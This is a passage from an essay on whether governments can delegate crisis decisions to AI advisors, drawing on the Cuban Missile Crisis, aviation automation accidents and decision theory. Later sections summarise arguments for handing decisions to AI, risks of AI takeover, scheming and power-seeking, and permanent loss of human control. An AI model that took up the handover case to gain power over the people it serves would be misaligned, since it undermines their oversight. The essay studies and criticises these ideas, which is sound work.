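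Kennedy also questioned the chiefs directly. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay, who led the air force, told him that a blockade would be almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. Two days later he asked the general who would have commanded the air strike whether it would destroy all the missiles. The general couldn't guarantee it, and a single surviving missile might have hit an American city. The Kaiser could have asked his railway officers the same sort of question.

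Kennedy had learned to do this from an earlier failure. In April 1961 he approved a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs without pressing his military advisors hard enough on their doubts, and the landing failed within three days.

It also helped that the navy had already worked on plans for a blockade, so that option was available when he chose it. He also had nearly a week to think before he told the public about the missiles. His brother Robert, the attorney general and a member of ExComm, wrote in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. A council with six hours would have even less time to change its mind.

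Kennedy's success doesn't prove that he chose well, because a blockade could also have led to war and the Americans were lucky in several ways. Rival advisors can also miss the same facts. The Soviet Union had around 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and short-range nuclear weapons that nobody on ExComm knew about. An invasion would have been far more dangerous than either its supporters or its critics believed. Still, Kennedy was choosing among options that different people had prepared, and he didn't have to rely on the chiefs to evaluate their own advice.

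### Questioning and supervising officers

The political scientist Eliot Cohen argues in *Supreme Command* (2002) that good war leaders habitually question their generals in detail about military matters. He opposes the common view that politicians should set the goals of a war and then leave soldiers to fight it. His examples are Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. Churchill repeatedly demanded explanations from his chiefs of staff but seldom overruled them. Clemenceau, who led France at the end of the First World War, visited the front constantly and listened to two senior generals, Foch and Pétain, who disagreed about how to fight. Ben-Gurion spent weeks in 1947 interviewing the commanders of what would become Israel's army.

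Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue". Both sides speak bluntly, but the politician has the last word. The questions are useful even when the politician agrees in the end, because a general who expects them has to think through his reasons and prepare alternatives. A council could question an AI advisor in the same way, for instance by asking what would have to be true for the blockade to be the better choice.

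Cohen picked four leaders who won, which is the obvious weakness in his case. Hitler also argued with his generals over details, and his interference led to some terrible decisions. The Kaiser interfered as well. According to Mombauer, he enjoyed taking part in army manoeuvres but had no talent for it, and Moltke accepted his post only on condition that the Kaiser's role in them shrank. Leaders who question their advisors also need to know enough to ask about the right things and notice an evasive answer. Ben-Gurion's weeks of study are probably a better model than the Kaiser's outbursts, but few heads of government have that much time.

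Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) is more about incentives. He treats civilian leaders as principals and the armed forces as their delegate, and asks when the delegate will do what the civilians want. Officers who do so are "working", in his terms, and those who pursue their own preferences are "shirking". An officer can work very hard and still shirk, for example by exaggerating the cost of a policy he dislikes, delaying it or leaking to the press. Moltke's silence about a long war would probably count as shirking too.

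A simplified version of Feaver's argument is that an officer will work if

pC > g,

where g is what he gains by shirking, p is the chance that the civilians find out, and C is what he loses if they do. If he gains 10 by exaggerating a risk and would lose 40 by being caught, the civilians need to catch him more than a quarter of the time. They can raise p by supervising him closely or by listening to rival services and outside experts. They can raise C by threatening his career, or reduce g by choosing officers who already agree with them. Supervision costs time, so sensible civilians will watch some officers more closely than others.

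### How AI advisors differ from officers

An AI advisor could be better than Moltke's staff at keeping options open. The staff needed about a year to prepare a deployment, so once Moltke dropped the eastern plan, nobody could bring it back in an evening. An AI system might draft eastern and western plans and several compromises in an afternoon, and update them every week. But a leader also needs trains, fuel and trained crews in place to carry out a plan, and somebody has to decide in advance which plans to fund. If rivals plan just as quickly, leaders may also lose the days of argument that changed Kennedy's mind.

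The incentives Feaver describes apply less well to AI advisors. Officers want promotion and fear disgrace. Moltke lost command of the army six weeks into the war, after the German retreat from the Marne. An AI system has no career, and nobody knows whether the prospect of being replaced would affect its advice in a useful way. If C is zero, catching the system more often won't deter it, although it will still help the council decide whether to keep using it. The council would have to rely much more on testing and choosing the system beforehand. On the other hand, an AI advisor has no regiment or budget to protect, though the company that sells it may want the contract renewed.

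An AI advisor's loyalty is also harder to judge than an officer's. German officers swore a personal oath to the Kaiser, and many despised civilian politicians, so their loyalty was clear even when it was unhelpful to the chancellor. An officer also has to live in the country his advice affects. An AI system's behaviour depends on how its developer trained it and who writes its instructions, and a council's members may not know much about either.

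Officers' divided loyalties can even be useful to a leader. An admiral will readily criticize the air force's plan because he belongs to a different service and has thirty years of different training. Ten copies of one AI system share the same training, so a council that consulted them would probably hear much less disagreement than Kennedy did.

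## What do autopilots show?

An autopilot steers an aircraft towards targets its crew has chosen. The pilot picks a mode, such as holding an altitude or climbing at a steady rate, and enters a number. The system then keeps adjusting the controls to match it. On 1 June 2009, for example, the crew of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had selected Mach 0.80, or 80% of the speed of sound. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes one system adjusting the engines to reach that speed while the autopilot countered the turbulence. The crew still chose the route, and had just turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid a storm.

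The pilot therefore mainly delegates carrying out a decision, while the council in the island crisis delegates the analysis and keeps the vote and control of the ships.

An autopilot also has an unusually clear mandate. Its goal is a number the pilot sets on a panel, its scope is the aircraft's controls, and its limits are the conditions in which the manufacturer has tested it and a regulator has approved it. If its sensor readings become unreliable, it disconnects and the pilot flies. Hardly anyone thinks a captain gives up command by using an autopilot, so autopilots are probably the best example for the endorsement reply.

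### Why pilots let go of the stick

When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps her hands off the control stick. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the flight computer sets the angle the jet needs to clear the deck, and that correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's flight manual, the pilot should try to "remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely.

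If the pilot held the stick, she would have more control over the jet's nose but less over whether she crashes into the sea. The computer flies the jet for a few seconds, but she keeps her agency in all three senses because she wants to get into the air, can explain on the ground why letting go helps, and decided to launch.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014, can take control from the pilot. A computer predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the computer rolls it upright, pulls it up and gives control back. The system has saved pilots who blacked out in hard turns. Its designers made it wait until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up already, so it rarely overrides anyone who is still making decisions. It takes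 no decision away from an unconscious pilot, and saving his life lets him make decisions later.

Kahn concludes that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. That seems right about catapult launches, where the human is slower and everyone agrees on the goal. But a human may still add something when people disagree about the goal, as they might about how much risk an island is worth.

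### Air France 447 and the sudden return of control

Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured the Air France jet's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots were in control. The one flying pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute the jet had climbed too high, slowed too much and stalled, meaning the air was meeting the wings at too steep an angle for them to hold the jet up. Pushing the nose down ends a stall, but he mostly kept it up. The jet hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

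The original fault was fairly small. The speed displays were wrong for at most about a minute, and the engines worked throughout. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, he couldn't work out what was happening either.

BEA doesn't put all the blame on the copilots, who had never practised flying by hand or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. No message on their screens clearly told them that the speed readings disagreed. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to use the emergency manoeuvre for lost speed readings, and had often dismissed the stall warning as irrelevant. BEA concludes that the safety model had a basic weakness because it relied on a surprised crew to steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure, but a crew that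 couldn't steady the aircraft couldn't diagnose the problem either.

The copilot may also have kept following a machine after he took the controls. The Airbus had a flight director, which displays a pair of crossbars to show the pilot where to point the nose. It is an advisor because it doesn't move anything itself. The crossbars disappeared and came back several times, and shortly before the long stall warning they indicated a slight nose-up order. BEA thinks he probably tried to follow them. The procedure for unreliable speed readings recommends switching the flight director off for this reason, but the crew never started that procedure.

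A council could make the same mistake. In a crisis, it might reject its AI advisor's recommendation and think it had taken back the decision, while still using the advisor's map of the rival's ships and list of possible responses.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had explained much of this 26 years earlier, mainly with examples from industrial plants. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves the operator with the rest, including the cases that were too hard to automate. The operator loses skill because she no longer gets the easy work that used to keep her in practice. Yet she has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

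The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge says that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what it was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds can't do that. Even a formerly expert operator may overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or her own corrections are making the plant swing. The Air France jet rolled from side to side in much this way after the copilot took the controls.

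Watching the machine more closely isn't much of a solution. After about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, and if managers make them write down the readings, they can do it without noticing what the numbers are. Bainbridge calls monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a deeper reason, which applies directly to AI advisors. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the human has no good basis for saying which ones to accept.

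So a right to take over can be empty, because the people who hold it may no longer have the skill to use it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, give a mathematical model of how this could happen. Skill runs from 0 to 1, grows when people do tasks themselves and decays when they delegate them. If people always delegate a fixed share *p* of the tasks, and delegation erodes skill twice as strongly as practice builds it, their skill settles at

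(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*).

In the model, delegating a tenth of the work leaves a skill of about 0.82, and delegating half leaves 0.33. But if people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do, and less whenever it does worse, the middle outcomes become unstable. People end up either doing everything themselves or delegating everything and losing the skill. A better AI makes full delegation more likely. This is a reason to decide in advance how much of the work people will do themselves, rather than adjust it to recent results, although the model isn't evidence about real councils.

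Bainbridge's own remedies are similar. Operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training should cover general strategies as well as known failures. When a machine fails, the failure should be obvious. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. A council could apply the first idea by handling some minor disputes without the advisor.

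These remedies have drawbacks, and checking can even make things worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance fell with computer help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She also thinks the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on human training, since the operators will rarely have to step in. A finance minister might find that hard to accept if an AI advisor was bought partly to save on analysts.

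### Überlingen and two conflicting orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with a crew of two were on a collision course over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was also guiding a third aircraft from a second workstation, his phone lines were faulty, and maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his screen.

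Both jets carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, as a last resort, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still fly the plane, so TCAS is closer to an AI advisor than an autopilot is. The German investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs what happened.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
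| About 35 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and the Boeing's captain complies |
| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the advice to climb, and the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller, who doesn't know about the TCAS advice, repeats his order |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear the message |
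| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people died. BFU found that the Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. International rules were unclear too. BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't already ordered a descent. So their choice probably depended on which instruction reached them first, and the controller's order came about seven seconds before the TCAS advice.

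In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS advice priority over a controller's instructions, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The rule requires pilots to follow a machine's advice without checking it. There is a good reason for this, even though the trap argument seems to warn against such deference. TCAS coordinates its advice to the two crews, and a crew that climbs is safe only if the other descends. A pilot who substitutes her own judgement therefore endangers both aircraft, even if her judgement is usually excellent. Nobody on either aircraft wants a collision, and the rule applies only to a narrow emergency that lasts seconds.

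A council also needs a rule for when its AI advisor and its intelligence chief disagree. If the advisor always wins, the council has made a decision handoff on every disputed question, and if the chief always wins, it might as well have no advisor on those questions. The council might instead agree beforehand to choose whichever response is easiest to reverse. That would often work, but in the island crisis the most cautious response is to protest and wait, and the island could be hard to get back afterwards. Even so, it is better to argue about the rule before a crisis than during one.

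### The Boeing 737 MAX and undisclosed delegation

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the jet crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that Indonesian investigators found no information about MCAS in the flight manual or the crew's training.

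The Lion Air pilots could not have endorsed this delegation, because nobody had told them about MCAS. They also couldn't look it up or practise for its failure. Someone who is supposed to be the safeguard against a system needs to know that it exists. MCAS could work against the pilot's control inputs, and Boeing was counting on pilots to deal with it if it failed. They therefore needed to know about it, even though no pilot knows every piece of software on board and an airline's managers might say that they had accepted the aircraft as a whole.

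The official American findings go beyond the manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, blames faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, a lack of transparency at Boeing, and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists "conflicted representation" among the causes. This refers to the FAA letting some of a manufacturer's employees check the manufacturer's work on the FAA's behalf. A government would have a similar problem if it relied on a developer to test the developer's own AI advisor.

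Disclosure isn't enough on its own, and pilots also needed limits on MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the system after the first crash, and the second one still happened. Boeing later changed the software so that it acts only if two sensors agree, acts only once in response to a faulty reading, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the control column. It also updated the manuals and training.

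AI advisors make undisclosed delegation easy. Suppose a council approves a system to track ships and list possible responses, and the developer then adds a filter that drops any response with less than a 10% chance of success. The screen looks the same, so the council doesn't know it is now delegating part of its choice of options. Its original vote can't count as endorsing that delegation.

### How far the comparison goes

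A pilot can compare her altitude with the one she selected, but a council has no instrument to measure how close it is to keeping the island without a war. Strategic advice also has no certified range. Engineers can test an autopilot in thousands of flights, while serious crises are too rare to test an AI advisor that way. Even with such testing, engineers misunderstood how ice affected the Airbus's probes. The Air France autopilot disconnected when the speed readings disagreed, whereas an AI advisor that receives three contradictory intelligence reports may still produce an assessment that glosses over the contradictions.

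Strategy also involves an adversary. Ice on a probe misleads a pilot by accident, but a rival that learned how the advisor recognises a bluff could deliberately arrange its ships to look like one. The advisor might then be least reliable in the crises that matter most, and its users could hardly predict this from a good record against other rivals.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that people can shut down from those that somebody has to keep stable, like an aircraft in flight. Most government decisions are of the first kind. A cabinet that loses confidence in its advisor on pension reform can switch it off and take another three months to decide. The island crisis is more like the aircraft, although six hours is much longer than the Air France copilots had.

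The most important difference is that an autopilot doesn't change its user's aims. An AI advisor that describes an island as vital, or a rival as desperate, can change how much the council is willing to risk, and afterwards the council may have no independent record of what it originally wanted. The comparison holds best for the advisor's tasks that are most like flying, such as updating a map of the ships or calculating their arrival times. A council could delegate those tasks on much the same terms as a pilot does, but it could not delegate the ranking of its responses on those terms.

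## If an AI advisor judges better, is anything lost by following it?

Strategic advice as a whole is hard to score, but a council can score some of the forecasts behind it. AI systems now make such forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters.

### How good AI forecasts are

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

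The choice of bot still matters a good deal. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, and the four best individual forecasters were human.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above these superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often ask about one-off events. The Metaculus comparison is more direct, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

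Ministers are not professional forecasters, so an advisor that ties with professionals will probably beat most councils. But a council mainly needs conditional forecasts, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts first among the remaining challenges. An ordinary forecast estimates whether the Democrats will win the next election, while a conditional one estimates how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The council wants to know what the rival will do if the council raises the alert or if it sends ships, and only the forecast for the option it chooses will ever be scored.

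If the council always takes the advice, it can check only forecasts about the responses that the advisor recommended. It could learn about the others by sometimes choosing the response that looked second best. It might take that risk in a dispute over fishing licences, but it is very unlikely to do so when facing a blockade.

### When it is rational to delegate everything

If the advisor does judge better, then by Raz's test the council has a good reason to follow it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) works out how much better a delegate has to be to justify delegation when the principal is unsure of the delegate's beliefs and values.

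The simplest example has two possible states of the world, which the principal thinks are equally likely. In the island crisis, the two states could be a rival that is bluffing and one that isn't.

| | Rival is bluffing | Rival is not bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from sending ships | 1 | −1 |
| Payoff from holding back | −1 | 1 |
| Advisor's probability of a bluff | 80% | 10% |
| Advisor's choice | Send ships | Hold back |

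On its own, the council expects 0 from either option, because each is equally likely to gain or lose 1. If the rival is bluffing, the advisor expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from sending ships, so it sends them. If the rival isn't bluffing, the advisor expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from sending them, so it holds back. The advisor chooses correctly in both cases, so the council expects 1 by delegating.

The advisor is never certain, but the council is assumed to be certain that the advisor leans the right way, which is a strong assumption. If the council thinks the advisor leans the right way with probability *q*, it expects 2*q* − 1 by delegating. That is still above 0 whenever *q* is more than a half, so for this one decision the council should delegate to any advisor it thinks is more likely to lean the right way than the wrong way.

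Delegating every possible decision takes much more. Herrmann and colleagues start from an earlier theorem about a principal and a delegate with the same values. It is rational for the principal to delegate any decision whatever if, and only if, she totally trusts the delegate, which means that

E[X | the delegate expects X ≥ t] ≥ t for every X and t.

Here X is any uncertain payoff, t is any number, and E is the principal's own expectation. In words, whenever she learns that the delegate expects a payoff of at least t, she expects at least t too.

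This condition fails if the advisor is even slightly overconfident. Let X be 1 if peace holds and 0 if war breaks out. Suppose the council believes that when its advisor puts the chance of peace at 99%, the real chance is 95%. The council's expectation of X is then 0.95, which is below 0.99, so it doesn't totally trust the advisor. This matters when deciding whether to send a naval patrol that gains 3 if peace holds and loses 97 if it doesn't. The advisor expects 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 97 = 2 and would send the patrol. The council expects 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 97 = −2 and would rather do nothing.

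There is a second requirement if the delegate's values may differ too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should then delegate everything only if the delegate shares every strict preference between actions that she would have if she knew exactly what it believed and wanted. The proof assumes that the range of possible actions is wide enough and that both sides are ideally rational, which neither councils nor AI systems are. They expect the problem to be harder with real AI systems, whose goals are more obscure.

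This result implies that if a council can rationally trust the advisor with everything but keeps its vote anyway, it will have no reason to vote against the advisor when it fully understands the advisor's views. If the council can describe a kind of case in which it would overrule the advisor despite that understanding, it has a reason to keep at least those decisions for itself.

### Delegating only some decisions

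A principal can sensibly delegate a narrow class of decisions to someone she disagrees with. Herrmann and colleagues imagine that somebody will offer her a bet that pays 1 − *x* if it rains and costs her *x* if it doesn't. She doesn't know *x* yet, and she puts the chance of rain at 50%. The delegate will put it at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the delegate is far too cautious, because she is sure that it will rain if the delegate says 60% and stay dry if the delegate says 40%.

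She should delegate whatever *x* turns out to be. At *x* = 0.5, for example, she expects to gain nothing by deciding alone. The delegate accepts the bet only when rain is coming, which earns her 0.5 half of the time, so she expects to gain 0.25 by delegating. At *x* = 0.9, the delegate turns down the bet even when its figure is 60%, although she would then be sure of winning. She disagrees with that choice, but she loses nothing compared with deciding alone, since she would have refused the bet too.

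An advisor could help her even more than this delegate. If she hears "60%" before she chooses, she can take the bet at *x* = 0.9 and win 0.1. So a principal who knows how to interpret a forecast can do better by hearing it and then deciding than by handing over the decision. Even someone who cares only about results has this reason to prefer AI advisors to AI deciders. It applies only if the principal has time to choose and knows her advisor's habits, which a council learns slowly.

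An advisor that knows more may still choose worse for someone whose values differ from its own. In another of the examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, and Alice can open it or leave it. On her own she opens it, because it holds 2 on average. Bob learns one number that isn't in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his choices would earn her about 2.33 on average. But his own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal chances, so he opens some boxes she would want to leave and leaves some she would want to open. Her average falls to about 1.92, less than the 2 she would get by deciding for herself, because his different values lower it by 0.42 and his knowledge raises it by only 0.33.

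In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange defends partial deference about beliefs. He argues that an AI system's verdict should be one reason among others for the user, rather than replacing the user's own reasons as Raz thought an authority's directive should. In practice, the user defers unless the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably didn't account for.

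The rule is easy to apply to a map of ships, which people can validate every week. But in a serious crisis the first exception would nearly always apply, because nobody has validated the advisor on wars with this rival. The council would have to stop and reconsider when it had the least time. Lange admits that the account is demanding, and in strategy it may serve more as a warning than as a method.

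### Decisions that arise because of the delegate

A capable delegate also changes which decisions come up. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of problems and options open to a delegate its reach. Suppose Alice and Bob now have the same beliefs and values, but she can reach only three boxes while he can reach those and two better ones. If each faces one of their boxes at random, Alice expects about 0.67 and Bob expects 1.9. She gains by delegating to him even though he judges no better than she does, and she could pay him up to 1.23 to do it. She might even gain by delegating to someone who wanted to hurt her, if his worst option for her was better than her own best one.

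Reach can also do harm. Suppose a council makes the right call in 70% of crises, and gains 1 when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong. It averages 0.4. An advisor that is right 90% of the time would raise this to 0.8 if the crises stayed the same. But with the advisor, the council can respond within minutes, so it might answer provocations it once ignored, and its rival might do the same. If the council loses 10 for each mistake in these faster crises, its average falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Any loss above 5 per mistake would leave it worse off than it was without the advisor. Comparing the advisor's forecasts with the council's would not reveal this harm, because the advisor's forecasts are better.

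A council should therefore ask what its crises will be like once it has the advisor, as well as whether the advisor would have handled past crises better than the council did. Future crises are harder to predict than the advisor's accuracy because they depend partly on what the council's rivals do.

### The case for handing decisions to AI

Some people think humans should eventually hand over most important decisions to AI. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. Evolution didn't design humans to be good, whereas developers can try to make an AI system as honest and compassionate as they like. It could also understand problems that no person can, and respond to new technology faster than any government.

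Bentham's Bulldog adds that nearly every past society did things its descendants found appalling, so ours is probably making serious moral mistakes too. The AI systems that take over should therefore be willing to revise their values after careful thought rather than lock in people's current values.

The essay sets conditions for a full handover to AI systems. People should first have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, have preferences that are stable but open to argument, and are much more intelligent than humans. The systems should also have done well at less important decisions, such as running a company. Before the full handover, people should spend a period making the most important decisions mostly in consultation with AI. AI advice therefore serves as a trial period, although ten years of running a company profitably is fairly weak evidence that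 its managers would handle a war well.

Bentham's Bulldog objects to keeping AI systems as advisors forever on the grounds that people would ignore the advice that matters most. If a superintelligent system told them that the suffering of wild animals was a huge moral problem, most of them probably wouldn't care. The trap argument assumes almost the opposite, that leaders normally follow advice they can't check. Both could be true, since a minister might accept whatever an advisor tells her about ships but reject its advice about wild animals. But the advice she rejects is then about what to aim at, and setting aims is a central part of human agency. Taking that choice away from her would be a loss of agency even if she was wrong about the animals.

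Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers to the worry that this would disenfranchise people. Voters already hand decisions to representatives, and perhaps only the quality of the decisions matters, not who makes them. Conscious digital minds might one day vastly outnumber humans, and denying them political rights would then disenfranchise far more beings. As a compromise, humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what to do with the rest of space.

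The comparison with representatives is weak on the most important point, because voters can dismiss a parliament after a few years, but humans could never vote out AI citizens who held a permanent majority. The argument from numbers depends on AI systems having interests of their own, and it concerns the distant future much more than whether a cabinet should follow its advisor next year. In any case, the essay accepts that humans would be "disempowered in some sense" and argues that this would be worth it, not that they would keep their agency.

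### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

Paul Christiano would delegate less to AI advisors. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want, learn about the world and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition affects deliberation by pushing people to adopt whatever beliefs help them win and to delegate to whichever AI system is available first.

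Christiano would like deliberation and competition to proceed separately. In his example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted, but each would worry about falling behind. If they had AI systems that reliably did what they wanted, those systems could earn money, fight and keep them safe in the meantime. Alice and Bob would take their time, and later tell the systems what to do with everything the systems had gained.

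The plan relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people could have their own AI systems use much the same strategies on their behalf as an AI system with alien goals could use to gain influence. People would then keep roughly their initial share of influence. That influence also has to be flexible, like money, so that people can decide later how to use it.

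In the endorsement reply's terms, Alice authorizes her AI system to protect her position but chooses the aims herself. That works well enough for money, because a country that gets richer can still pursue almost any aim. War is harder to separate from aims. If an AI system runs the island crisis while the council debates what the island is worth, the system still has to decide tonight how much risk of war to accept, and the war may have happened before the council reaches a conclusion.

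Deliberation can also go wrong without competition. People have to talk to each other to settle their disagreements, and they can mislead each other when they do. Christiano accepts that persuasion belongs partly to deliberation and partly to competition, and says he has no clean solution. He credits much of this worry to Wei Dai, who has written about it for years. For example, Bob's AI system might protect everything he owns while Alice's persuades him to adopt her goals, so that he keeps all of his influence but uses it for her aims.

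In the discussion under Christiano's post, Dai suggests that competition may have kept deliberation sane. The habits of argument that came out of the European Enlightenment spread largely because societies without them were conquered or fell behind. If AI systems took over the competing, people might drift into strange beliefs with nothing to correct them. Dai thinks people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value this way, partly because they might ask their AI systems to make bad ideas permanent.

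Christiano guesses at a loss of about 10% from mistakes that the wisest living people would avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He sees little evidence that societies would get stuck in bad ideas for good. Neither of them has data that could settle the matter. But even on Christiano's numbers the loss is large. He would consider forbidding some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, so that people couldn't lock in a view they would later regret. Mill gave a similar reason for refusing to enforce a slavery contract.

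People may also fail to recognise a good strategy. Suppose an AI advisor recommends giving the rival a valuable fishing ground because it expects a long chain of events to end with the rival dropping its claim to the island. The council can't follow the chain, so it must either take the plan on trust or turn it down and risk losing to a less cautious rival, as the trap argument describes. So the more closely people supervise the systems that compete for them, the less plausible the strategy-stealing assumption becomes.

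Redwood Research suggests a partial solution to this. People could at first fill in where AI systems are weak, for example by making the strategic choices themselves if a system is safe to rely on for everything else. Eventually, though, this might be too slow to compete. Time is also a problem for Christiano, who imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation, but conceded that this might not be realistic.

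### Trusting too early and deciding too long

Leaders could also get the timing wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft posted for comments, gives the AI Futures Project's view that most powerful people in charge of AI programmes will make the trust handoff too early and the decision handoff too late. In this view, they will put AI systems in a position to take over while the risk still outweighs the benefit, then insist on keeping a human in the loop long after the human only causes delay. For a while, the world might face the risk of an AI takeover and still miss most of the good AI could do.

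A council would have both problems on a small scale if it got all its information from one advisor and then spent five of its six hours debating each recommendation with no way to judge it.

The AI Futures Project isn't confident about its forecast and concedes that such a period might make sense, because an honest AI system can still have different values from the people it works for. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that handing over decisions will probably go well only if the AI systems are wise about questions that are very hard to check, really try to answer them well, and don't seek power. He thinks the need for wisdom and real effort may be the larger obstacle in practice. If he is right, a human who seems only to slow things down may sometimes be preventing bad decisions that nobody has noticed.

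The forecast seems more convincing about trust than about decisions. A council can hand its trust to AI without a vote, as it gradually stops using its other sources. Whether a handoff comes "too late" depends on the decision. Many governments will probably keep people updating maps of ships for longer than is useful, but they could easily let AI systems rank military responses too soon.

Kokotajlo also gives a reason to make a trust handoff deliberately. Two states that want a treaty may not trust each other's leaders to keep it, but they might trust suitably built AI systems to enforce it. An AI enforcer might therefore get the two states in the earlier game the outcome they both preferred, but only by gaining power over both.

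### Wise choices that give control away

Decision theory compares the outcomes a principal can expect under each arrangement. Unless the comparison includes a value for choosing for oneself, who chooses matters only through its effect on those outcomes. The theory can therefore recommend a transfer of control that nobody can reverse.

Suppose the council faces the bluffing decision this year and another like it in ten years. There is a 30% chance that the country's aims change so much in between that a choice once worth 1 is worth −1. The advisor would keep serving the old aims. The council can decide alone both times, delegate for good, or delegate with the right to take the decision back.

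| | This year | In ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate for good | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Delegate, with a right to take it back | 1 | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 | 1.7 |

The right to take the decision back is worth 0.3, so the council should insist on it if it can. But if the only offer is permanent, the council should accept it rather than refuse. Even if the chance of a change in aims were 90%, delegating permanently would be worth 0.2 in total, which is still more than nothing. A sensible council could therefore sign and leave people ten years later stuck with an advisor that worked against what they wanted.

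Kokotajlo compares a decision handoff to a child king who leaves the kingdom to his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would need to study the vizier's mind, not the king's. The king may be right to listen, because a child would govern badly. But if he grows up wanting peace when the vizier wants war, he may, like Bainbridge's operators, be out of practice.

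## Can people who take AI advice still check it and refuse it?

A council that approves every recommendation may do so simply because the advice is good. A better test is whether it treats bad advice differently, and whether its members notice when an advisor has steered them. A premise of the trap argument is that leaders normally follow recommendations they can't check. In experiments, many volunteers followed wrong advice even when they could have checked it in a minute or two, which suggests that the problem is broader.

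### How often people follow wrong answers

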